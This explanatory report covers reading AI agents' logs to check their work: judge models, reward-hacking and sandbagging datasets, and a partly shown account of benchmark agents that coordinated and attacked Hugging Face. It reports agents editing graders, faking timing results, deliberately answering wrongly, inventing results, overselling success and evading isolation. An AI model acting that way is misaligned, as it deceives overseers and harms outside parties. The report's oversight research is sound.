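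Tracing probably saves the most time after the reviewer has found an error. Suppose 12 of a report's 300 claims are based on outdated casualty statistics, and she finds one of them. If the log links each claim to the notes behind it, a program can immediately list the other 11. Without those links, she would have to look for the 11 among the remaining 299 claims.

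## What reviewers can learn by questioning a detailed log

A log records which pages the agents opened, what code they ran and which results they dropped, so a reviewer can check whether a report describes its method correctly. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for flawed practice in machine-written research. The model did no better than chance with the paper alone, but it was right 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The agents' written reasoning is the least trustworthy part of a log, as it often omits things that influenced an answer.

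### Questions a finished report can't answer

Suppose the transport department's reviewer wants to know where "about a quarter" came from. She can search the log for every mention of Lindhaven. The UK AI Security Institute documents a scanner that finds text patterns in transcripts without a language model. Her search returns the newspaper article, the sub-agent's note, the draft and the final report. The article contains both the 24% and the 15% on comparable streets. A second search, for "15%", finds that figure only in the article, so the sub-agent left out the comparison when it wrote its note. A search for "24%" would have missed the final sentence, where the figure has become "about a quarter", so names are often safer search terms than numbers.

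She can also compare the method a report describes with the code the agents ran. Luo and colleagues gave two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a classification task in which they had randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A properly tested method could not be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. The code showed that in five runs the system had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and it did not always disclose this in the paper.

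Logs also preserve results that the agents discarded. In one of the CRUX runs, an agent concluded that no signal from inside a model would help to detect harmful changes in the data. Kirgis and colleagues found in the log that the agent had considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It never changed course again, although it had more than 100 hours left before its original deadline. A reader who knows this will give the negative conclusion less weight.

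If the developer saved the state of a run, they can resume the run from that point with one input changed. Suppose the department asks whether the writing agent would still have credited the speed limit with the whole fall if the note had mentioned the comparison streets. The developer restores the state from just before the synthesis step, then runs the rest 20 times with the original note and 20 times with the comparison streets' 15% figure added. The repeats are needed because the model's output varies by chance. If the causal claim appears in 18 of the reports based on the original note and two of those based on the fuller one, the missing comparison explains most of the error. If it still appears in 15 of the reports based on the fuller note, the writing agent needs fixing too.

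Luo and colleagues ran a test like this to find out whether test scores affect how each system picks the best of its candidate studies. Researchers normally keep these scores out of such decisions, because a method chosen for its test score will look better than it is. From the logs, the team took sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on every score, then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate in 82% of 200 trials and never picked the bottom one. After the reversal, it picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 31.5% of trials and the one with the worst in 49%. The choice clearly depended on test scores, which a reader who saw only the winning study could not have known.

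Finally, the reviewer can question a language model that has the log in its context. If she asks whether any agent opened the town's evaluation, the model might answer, "No. One sub-agent opened a newspaper article about it," with a link to the tool call. She can follow the link to confirm the claim about the article in seconds. The "no" is harder to confirm because it is reliable only if the model covered every transcript. To check it, she would do better to have a program list every page the agents opened.

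### When logs change the result

τ-Bench Airline tests whether agents can work in an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The usual score, pass^*k*, estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task *k* times in a row. For *k* = 5, with *c* successes in *n* attempts at a task:

score on one task = ways to choose 5 of the *c* successes ÷ ways to choose 5 of the *n* attempts

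An agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task scores 56 ÷ 252, or 22%, on that task. The benchmark averages these scores over all tasks, so a task that no agent can pass lowers every agent's result.

In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues looked for such tasks in the logs of 13 models. They started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and that the more capable agents failed relatively often, which suggests a fault in the task. Two judge models then compared the transcripts with the airline's policy and the answer key, and the team checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In one, the cabin-upgrade tool changed only the price. In several others, the answer key required a cancellation that the policy forbids.

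Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score had understated performance by nearly half. Judging from the two averages, agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

Removing nearly impossible tasks raises the average no matter why they are hard, so the result depends on the faults being real. A separate check by an Amazon team supports most of them. It flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25. But the judges had instructions to skip runs that the benchmark had marked as successful, so the analysis could find runs wrongly marked as failures but was unlikely to find any wrongly marked as successes.

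The logs also showed a weakness that was not visible in the score. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

Other evaluators have found similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use in an analysis of 6,390 transcripts. Reviewers who see only a pass rate can mistake either problem for a lack of ability.

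Luo and colleagues' detection experiment is closer to auditing a research report. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, and half of each set contained the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for one flaw at a time, following rules about what to check:

| Flaw | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code | Flawed projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects flagged with logs and code |
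|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy or unrepresentative benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The gap may partly reflect how Luo and colleagues built the test. Because the systems rarely or never let test data into training on their own, the team inserted this flaw into existing projects by changing the code and the logs. They describe no matching change to the papers, so the papers may have contained no clue to it. Real papers can also lack clues if their authors don't mention a flaw. The team also supplied logs and code together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

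The false-positive rate matters more in practice than in a test where half the projects are flawed. If 10 of 100 projects had a flaw, an auditor this accurate would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90. Fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right, so a person would have to check each one. A newer model might do better, and nobody has run the same comparison with human auditors.

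A log also shows what agents did more clearly than why they did it. The CRUX researchers had the same logs but disagreed about whether the agents had failed because they lacked creativity, judged poorly or fixated on an early idea. They warn that they may have been more likely to notice failures that fitted their expectations.

### A run of 13 million tokens on one timeline

The searches above work when the reviewer knows what to ask. Transect, an open-source package that Pilditch and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to help when she doesn't. It builds a picture of a run in four steps:

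1. A program numbers the models' outputs and places them on a shared axis of turns. The axis gives their recorded order, not the time between them.
2. Structural scanners extract facts from the log without a language model, such as token counts, context compactions and the points where sub-agents start and return.
3. Judged scanners use a judge model to label what the agents were doing. The evaluator fixes the list of possible labels in advance, with help from experts where necessary.
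4. The report displays these layers one above another. Each label or event links to the turns it came from.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the package on a CRUX run about detecting changes in data. The orchestrator made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents. It also received 57 messages from a human operator and went through eight context compactions. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work.

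The judge model labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of them. Merging neighbouring outputs with the same label gave 129 phases, which a reviewer can look through in minutes. A shaded strip marks the outputs where the labels disagreed. Agreement shows only that the judge is consistent, since it could make the same mistake five times.

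In the timeline, the agent first spent a long stretch sorting out permissions and tools, often with the operator's help. Later, the run alternated between building and running tests, and ended with repeated rounds of writing and self-review. Writing and self-review took about three quarters of the tokens that Transect counted as new work. Developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000 tokens, less than 0.2%.

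Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues had the impression that the agent rarely came up with ideas, and the labels gave them a count that others can check. But they treat the count as weak evidence. Each output could have only one main label, so the judge may have missed an idea in a turn that was mostly about something else. The agent may also have done some of its thinking in text that the log didn't contain.

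The finding about citations is more useful for checking provenance. Citation sub-agents used about five million tokens, mostly while other agents were drafting and reviewing the manuscript. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the literature search was mainly used to support and polish the text. A source found after a sentence was written can't have been the basis for it, as with Deloitte's replacement references.

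Transect can also help a reviewer follow work between agents. A custom scanner found 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written, two thirds of them in the manuscript folder. In one case, a sub-agent received instructions to fix five major and four minor problems and then opened the review that listed them. Someone auditing the log would have to inspect the later edits to learn whether the sub-agent fixed any of the problems. The purpose of 558 of the 922 reads remained unclear.

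The demonstration shows what an experienced team can find with its own tool. It doesn't measure how much time the timeline saves or test whether other reviewers would reach the same conclusions. Pilditch and colleagues also had no independent human labels to compare with the judge's.

### What the reviewer sees in each tool

Transect is an extension of Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that each scanner turns a particular input from a transcript into a readable result. Ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and calls to tools that don't exist. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, the reviewer can open a result to see the model's explanation, with links to the messages it refers to.

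Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, handles broader questions about many runs. In Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a developer asks why one model does worse than another. Docent compares the two models' transcripts and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of an ICML keynote, describes Automated Information Triage. An expert first defines the evaluation's claim, the criteria for success and the milestones. Scanners and judge models then prepare evidence for an expert reviewer.

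| Tool | What the user supplies | What the reviewer sees | Way back to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Scout | A question or pattern for each scanner | A list of results with explanations | Links to individual messages |
| Docent | A question in plain language | A written report and the steps of the analysis | Citations to runs and other items |
| Transect | Background on the task and a list of activities | A timeline of the run | Links from labels and events to turns |
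| Automated Information Triage | Success criteria, milestones and rubrics | Key decisions and a narrative of the run | Links from evidence to its source |

For the Lindhaven sentence, Inspect Scout would probably be enough, because the reviewer has a precise question. A narrative is easier to read than a list of results, but it is another model-written account that somebody may need to check. The keynote's abstract lists as open questions how valid the signals are and where helping a reviewer becomes judging for her.

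Docent's reports have the same problem. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that an agent analysing logs can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or select examples that fit a misleading story. None of this is apparent in its final output. Transluce therefore has the agent write its analysis as a plan that the reviewer can inspect and optionally approve before it runs.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of step. A query selects data by a fixed rule, and a reading step sends each selected row to a language model. The department's plan might select every page the agents opened, then ask a model whether each one mentions a comparison group. If the query selected only the sub-agents' notes by mistake, no reading step could find the 15%, but the reviewer could spot the error in the plan. Each step can cite only what it received directly, so a summary of earlier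 summaries can't cite the original transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that judge models reintroduce some of the problems log analysis is meant to solve, and that reading million-token transcripts several times is expensive. But they argue that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They also think an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs.

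### Whether to believe the written reasoning

The most serious objection is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed explanation can still omit something that influenced the answer.

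*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used a different test on 16 models, removing one step of the reasoning at a time and recording whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the answer changed less than 18% of the time on tests of sentiment and mathematics. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning is false, because a model may write down a correct step that it doesn't need. This is especially likely when the task is as easy as judging whether a review is positive.

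These results differ so much between models that a reviewer would want figures for the agents that wrote her report, but she probably won't find them. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for faithful reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently. Some customers also can't read the original reasoning, only another model's summary of it.

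When agents later describe their work, they sometimes report things they never did. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists an investigation into the tendency of OpenAI's o3 to make up actions. In the CRUX runs, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which sub-agents invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrator had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five, so readers of the final papers would not have known about them.

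Suppose the department asks the sub-agent why it left out the 15%. After compaction, the sub-agent no longer has the article in its context, so it can only offer a reason that sounds plausible given its note. A different model with the full log could compare the article with the note, so it would have better evidence about the omission than the sub-agent.

The objection doesn't undermine most of what reviewers can learn from a log. The reviewer found the newspaper article through a tool call and its result, and Luo and colleagues found the substituted data in the code. Neither finding depends on the written reasoning.

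Reasoning can still be useful when it reveals something damaging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and wrote that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that the model didn't know the physics. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence, as the experiments with hints show.

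A developer can also test an explanation. Anthropic's CHIVE, a system from 2026, looks for unexpected behaviour in transcripts, proposes explanations and edits the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. It treats the measured outcomes as evidence, but not the explanations, however convincing. If the sub-agent attributed the missing 15% to a length limit on its notes, the developer could raise the limit and resume the run several times from just before the note. If the agent still left out the comparison in nearly every repeat, the length limit was probably not the reason.

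## How accurately language models read other agents' logs

In tests against human labels, the best judge models caught most cases of misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of benign logs. Their flags help a reviewer decide which logs to read first, but when misbehaviour is rare, most flagged logs are benign. Results depend on the judge model, the wording of its instructions and the logs in the test.

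### Logs with human labels

Researchers need logs with known correct labels to measure a judge's accuracy. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR mainly looked for reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task as intended) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

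| Type of transcript | Number | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | Ordinary runs |
| Giving up early, remarks about being tested, and other unusual behaviour | 81 | Ordinary runs |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour | 1,505 | Runs in which METR told the model to behave this way |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 | Ordinary runs |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | Ordinary runs |

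A few transcripts have more than one label, so the numbers add up to slightly more than the total. METR found the reward hacking by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "exploit", and having a model sort the runs. A person then reviewed every case. METR found no severe sandbagging this way, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. Claude's written reasoning often mentioned these instructions, and METR had another model remove the mentions.

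METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign transcripts are mislabeled. If the test had included them, even a perfect judge could have appeared to raise false alarms on about 6% of them, so METR reports results only for the transcripts that people had reviewed.

The judge read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated in every piece for context. It gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR set the threshold for flagging a transcript so that 5% of benign transcripts were flagged, which is roughly what its staff could check by hand during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. GPT-5 was the best judge overall.

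The 87% figure comes from only about 100 examples of reward hacking, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. It may also be too high for ordinary use, because the search methods probably found the more conspicuous cases. METR tested only whether models could tell misbehaving runs from entirely benign ones, which is easier than telling one kind of misbehaviour from another. The sandbagging figure is based almost entirely on examples of one model following instructions, and METR warns that these examples are often obvious.

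METR also hid the agents' written reasoning from the judge. This made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. Customers who can't read their agents' original reasoning would have the same disadvantage.

### The same test with newer judges

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

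In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem, but it edited the function that graded its work so that every answer passed. It described the plan in its reasoning, and every judge flagged the run. Other cases were harder, and the judges missed some of them.

Judges can also miss obvious cases. In METR's original test, an agent that was supposed to speed up some code altered the clock that the scorer used, which made the code seem 1,000 times faster. The judge, o4-mini, missed this and gave the run a score of 0.

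Much of the improvement in catching reward hacking may come from a different selection of transcripts rather than from better models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5, which METR had already tested, caught 98% of the reward hacking in the rerun. Hall and Thompson also kept the prompt close to METR's. METR has published only 7,179 of its 10,919 transcripts, to keep some tasks out of future training data.

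Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs, so the rerun doesn't measure how well those two models read them. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they wanted their results to stay comparable with METR's. An evaluator has to count refusals separately, because a program that treats "no answer" as "no problem found" would score each refusal on a bad log as a miss.

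MALT consists of test tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, which covers risky behaviour by agents working for real users. They conclude that current judges are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it.

Both MALT behaviours are also more obvious than most faults in a research report. Luo and colleagues' model, which looked for subtler flaws in machine-written research, had a similar catch rate but a much higher false-positive rate.

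### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company has 100,000 logs, 1% of them bad, and a judge that catches 80% of bad logs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The judge catches 800 of the 1,000 bad logs. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 sound ones, so only about 14% of the 5,750 flagged logs are bad. Checking every flagged log at ten minutes each takes about 960 hours, and 200 bad logs remain undetected.

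The share of real alarms depends heavily on how common the behaviour is:

| Share of logs that are bad | Bad logs caught | Bad logs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 2,080 hours |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% | 960 hours |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 850 hours |

According to OpenTools, there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study. At a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would mean 3% to 4% of the logs were bad.

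The judge still saves a lot of work. A reviewer would find one bad log in every 100 picked at random, but 14 in every 100 that raised an alarm. Some logs take weeks to read in full, though, so a reviewer can realistically check an alarm in ten minutes only if the judge points to the passage that raised it.

If 1% of logs are bad and the judge catches 80% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.8% for half its alarms to be real. Raising the threshold for an alarm lowers the false-positive rate but makes the judge miss more bad logs. METR found that most judges rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10, which leaves an evaluator few thresholds to choose from.

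### Estimating a rate without catching every case

In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of the logs. If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can recover the true rate of 1% with the correction used earlier for samples of claims. The correction uses only totals, so nobody has to work out which alarms are false, but this also means it can't help find the 200 missed logs.

A judge is therefore useful for estimating prevalence, but less so when the behaviour is rare. If the false-positive rate is assumed to be 5% but is really 5.5%, the judge flags about 6.2% of the logs, and the corrected estimate rises from 1% to almost 1.7%. MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts are enough to estimate a 5% false-positive rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points, so if the judge flags 5.75% of the logs, the true share of bad logs could be anywhere from 0% to 2.7%.

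The company could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of alarms. Checking 400 of the 5,750 would take 67 hours and find about 56 real ones, which would put the total number of real alarms between about 600 and 1,000. Dividing by the 80% catch rate gives a prevalence between roughly 0.75% and 1.25%. Any error in the catch rate would add to that uncertainty.

Changes in the share of bad logs are easier to estimate than the share itself. If the flagged share rises from 5.75% to 6.5% in a month, the share of bad logs has risen by about one percentage point, even if the company is slightly wrong about the false-positive rate. This holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may change if the agents start doing a different kind of work.

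Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used judge models to estimate rates of misalignment in 8,600 real coding sessions. One judge looked for agents that oversold their success. In one session, an agent reported converting a set of tests, although it had deleted one that failed. The other judge looked for agents that weakened the review of their work without permission. The judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset and severe weakening of review in 1.9%.

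With rates this low, most of the flagged sessions could be false alarms if the judges wrongly flagged even 1% of sessions. But the same judges found severe cases in only 0.1% and 0.0% of about 3,600 sessions from Transluce's own staff, so they can't have raised many false alarms there. The public sessions may contain more confusing cases, though. Zhang focused on avoiding false alarms when refining the definition of a severe case, which may have led the judges to miss real ones. She also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

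### Summaries that omit the important part

A reviewer who receives a judge's explanation instead of the log sees only what the judge included. When o4-mini missed the altered clock, it wrote that the agent had made valid improvements "without manipulating the scoring script". The explanation described the legitimate work in some detail but omitted the change to the clock, so nobody could have spotted the mistake without opening the log.

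A summary can also be accurate but too mild. A judge reading the Lindhaven log might write that the sub-agent "consulted coverage of the town's evaluation and noted its main result". Each part is defensible, but a reader would not guess that the agent never opened the evaluation or ignored the comparison streets. METR ran into a related problem when investigating the Hugging Face incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

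Anthropic describes an experiment in which an automated auditing agent had to identify three models that sabotaged their work. The agent's scores and written report were enough to identify only one of them. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the agent had scored highest for concerning behaviour. Three models are too few to estimate a meaningful error rate.

Judges also report things that are not in the log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends making the judge cite the relevant lines, which reduces such claims and lets a person check the rest quickly. Citations don't help with omissions, because a judge can't cite a passage it overlooked. The paper also advises splitting long transcripts, since models tend to overlook material in the middle.

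### Judges that read their own family's logs

A model may judge text from its own model family more leniently. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies that found models favouring their own outputs or those of similar models, and note that the size of the effect varies between datasets. An evaluator therefore has to measure it on the logs being audited.

METR's results don't establish how much favouritism affects the way models judge agents' logs. The judges based on Claude did rather poorly, and favouritism could have contributed because the sandbagging runs all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR suspects the cause was the prompt, which was the same for every model and hadn't been tuned for Claude. In another test, METR told the judges which model had produced a transcript and saw no difference in how well they detected sandbagging. This suggests that the name alone doesn't matter, although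 a judge could still respond to a familiar style.

A crossed test would give better evidence. Two judge models from different companies would read logs from both companies' agents, and people would label the same logs. If each judge missed 10% of the bad logs from the other company's agents and 25% of those from its own, favouritism would be the likely explanation. If one judge missed more bad logs than the other in both sets, it would be the weaker judge. Hall and Thompson say they are starting to study whether a company's models can audit each other faithfully.

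Using a single judge for every agent can still bias a comparison. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) used one fixed judge to check whether each model's final answer followed from its written reasoning, so that differences between judges couldn't affect the results. But if the judge is lenient towards one family, that family's models will look more consistent than the others.

### How the analyst's choices affect the result

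An analyst using a language model as a judge has to choose the model, write the rubric (the definitions and instructions for labelling) and decide whether to label single messages or whole transcripts. Three plausible models, three rubrics and two units of text already allow 18 possible analyses. Pilditch and colleagues warn that choices that each seem reasonable can together lead to a finding that nobody else can reproduce. An analyst who tries several versions and reports the most striking one makes this problem worse, even without intending to mislead.

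Dubois and colleagues changed their rubric while building a judge to detect when agents refuse cybersecurity tasks. After looking at the judge's results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal. The change made sense, but it means the same transcript can count as a refusal under one version of the rubric and as an honest attempt under the other.

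In MALT, METR labels a run as reward hacking if the agent attempts it, whether or not the attempt works. Counting only successful attempts would give a lower rate of reward hacking from the same transcripts.

The unit of analysis changes both the measured rate of a behaviour and the number of errors the judge makes. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain one bad message each, and every transcript has 100 messages, the behaviour affects 2% of transcripts but 0.02% of messages. Splitting a transcript into pieces also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1% false-positive rate per piece and independent errors, a benign transcript of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^20). Longer logs will therefore be flagged more often than short ones, even if the agents behaved equally well.

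In their analysis of the CRUX run, Pilditch and colleagues gave the judge up to three outputs before and after the one it was labelling. The judge never used the label "analysis design", although designing analyses is a normal part of research. The rubric allowed only one label per output. Allowing several could help show whether the agent skipped this work or did it alongside something else.

Transect keeps the rubric, the judge's settings and the judge's individual answers so that others can examine them. It also helps users test whether renaming a category without changing its definition changes the labels. If the labels change, the finding depends partly on the analyst's choice of name.

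### Agreement without accuracy

Analysts often run a judge several times or use several judges, then report how often the answers agree, which measures consistency rather than accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 logs are bad, and two judges both flag the same ten of them and nothing else. They agree on every log but miss half of the bad ones. Agreement is even less informative when a behaviour is rare. If 1% of logs are bad, two judges that never flag anything agree perfectly and are right 99% of the time.

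Different judges can make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. If an agent writes that all its tests passed, several judges may believe it, especially if the evidence against it is thousands of lines earlier. In the CRUX analysis, the judge and the agent were both Claude Opus models, and agreement between the judge's five labels couldn't show whether it favoured the agent.

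Combining judges helps more when their errors are independent. In the example of 100,000 logs, suppose a second judge with the same error rates reads the 5,750 flagged logs. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm 640 of the 800 real alarms and about 250 of the 4,950 false ones, so 72% of the remaining alarms would be real. Together, the two judges would miss 360 bad logs, compared with 200 for the first judge alone. In practice, different models often misjudge the same logs, so the second judge would probably remove fewer false alarms than this.

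Dubois and colleagues suggest that a person review the cases on which judges disagree, because these cases often reveal a vague definition. Someone also has to label a sample of the cases on which judges agree to find out whether the judges are right.

### How to validate a judge

Suppose the transport department wants a judge to compare each sub-agent's note with its source and flag notes that omit something important, such as the comparison streets in Lindhaven. Following Dubois and colleagues, the department could validate the judge like this:

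1. **Read some logs by hand.** The reviewer collects notes that omit something important and notes that are merely short. She uses these to define the behaviour and decide on the unit, which here is one note with its source.
2. **Write the rubric.** It defines each label and gives examples that do and don't qualify. The judge has to explain its reasoning and cite the relevant lines before it gives a label.
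3. **Test and revise.** The reviewer runs the judge on a small set of notes, reads its mistakes and clarifies the rubric. She repeats this on larger sets.
4. **Label a separate set.** People label new notes without seeing the judge's answers. The set includes notes that the judge flagged and notes that it accepted. Several people label each note, because they may disagree about what counts as important.
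5. **Run the final version once.** The department reports the catch rate, the false-positive rate and how often the human labellers agreed with each other.
6. **Repeat the test after any change.** A new model may interpret the same rubric differently, so the old error rates no longer apply.

The development of a refusal judge shows why the early steps matter. Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but agents refused in too many ways for this to work. They then wrote a rubric with four categories and tried it on 10 transcripts, then 20. Some judges continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so the team clarified the instructions. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, which follows the same guide, instructs its judge to distinguish ideas that a model only considered from those it settled on, since confusing the two would cause false alarms.

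In a test on 400 samples, the refusal judge chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of refusals the judge caught with the share of flagged cases that were real refusals, and a perfect score is 1. These results are much better than those on MALT, probably because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. But a single researcher labelled the validation set, and although the paper names GPT-5 as the judge, the scores it reports are for Claude Sonnet 4.

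After reviewing these results, the team revised the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the new version with its validation set again. A rubric tends to do well on the examples that prompted its revision, so this second comparison is weaker evidence than a test on new transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on a set that was not used to refine the rubric whenever possible. They also suggest a quick check of the finished labels. If a judge that looks for causes of failure flags more problems in successful runs than in failed ones, the rubric may be faulty.

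Dubois and colleagues consider the right size for the validation set an open question. Simple sampling theory gives a rough estimate. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 bad logs, and measuring a false-positive rate of about 5% to within one point takes about 1,800 sound logs. If 1% of logs are bad, a random sample would need about 6,000 logs to include 60 bad ones.

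When bad logs are rare, a random sample of the logs that the judge accepted will contain few of them. In the example of 100,000 logs, the judge accepted 94,250, including 200 bad ones that it missed, so a random sample of 500 accepted logs would contain about one bad log. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for rare cases with a broader judge first, or adding artificial examples, though these, like planted claims, may be easier to catch than real ones.

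## A large log investigation: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July and August 2026, three outside investigators used language models to read about 1,300 very long transcripts from agents that OpenAI had been testing. About 700 of these agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and worked out the main course of events. But until the last visit, their transcripts covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack, and they had to accept much of what their own analysis agents reported without verifying it.

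### The incident and the records it left

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. Those that joined the attack on Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the benchmark would score them.

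In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they studied the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, how far they worked together and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit, then invited the team back twice.

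| Visit | Transcripts available | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Draft a report without confident conclusions, because the full message data arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Estimate when each action happened, trace messages to their writers, scan every transcript for eight behaviours |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Test whether the data were nearly complete, add four scans, work out who had coordinated the agents |

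Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its original written reasoning, which OpenAI's customers normally can't see. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts were together as long as 10,000 novels. At 90,000 words a novel and 238 words a minute, reading them would take one person about 63,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Albergotti's estimate is probably too low, because it implies less than a million tokens per transcript, and many transcripts had several million.

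The other main source was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. More than a million of these were fragments of about 5,900 files, which the agents had cut into pieces to post. Only about 63,000 were identifiable ordinary messages. Treating every entry as a message would have overstated the number of messages the agents sent roughly 17-fold.

The messages were also hard to understand out of context. The first one on the board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, in which an agent with an impossible task asked the others for ideas. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of a second agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

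### Twelve sweeps through the transcripts

For most of the analysis, the team used what it calls classifier sweeps. Each sweep looked for one kind of behaviour in every transcript:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, read a transcript in stretches short enough to fit in its context window. It listed the most relevant entries in each stretch, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
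2. An analysis agent running on the same model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It looked up some of them in the transcripts, and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
3. The analysis agent wrote one or more documents on how common the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.
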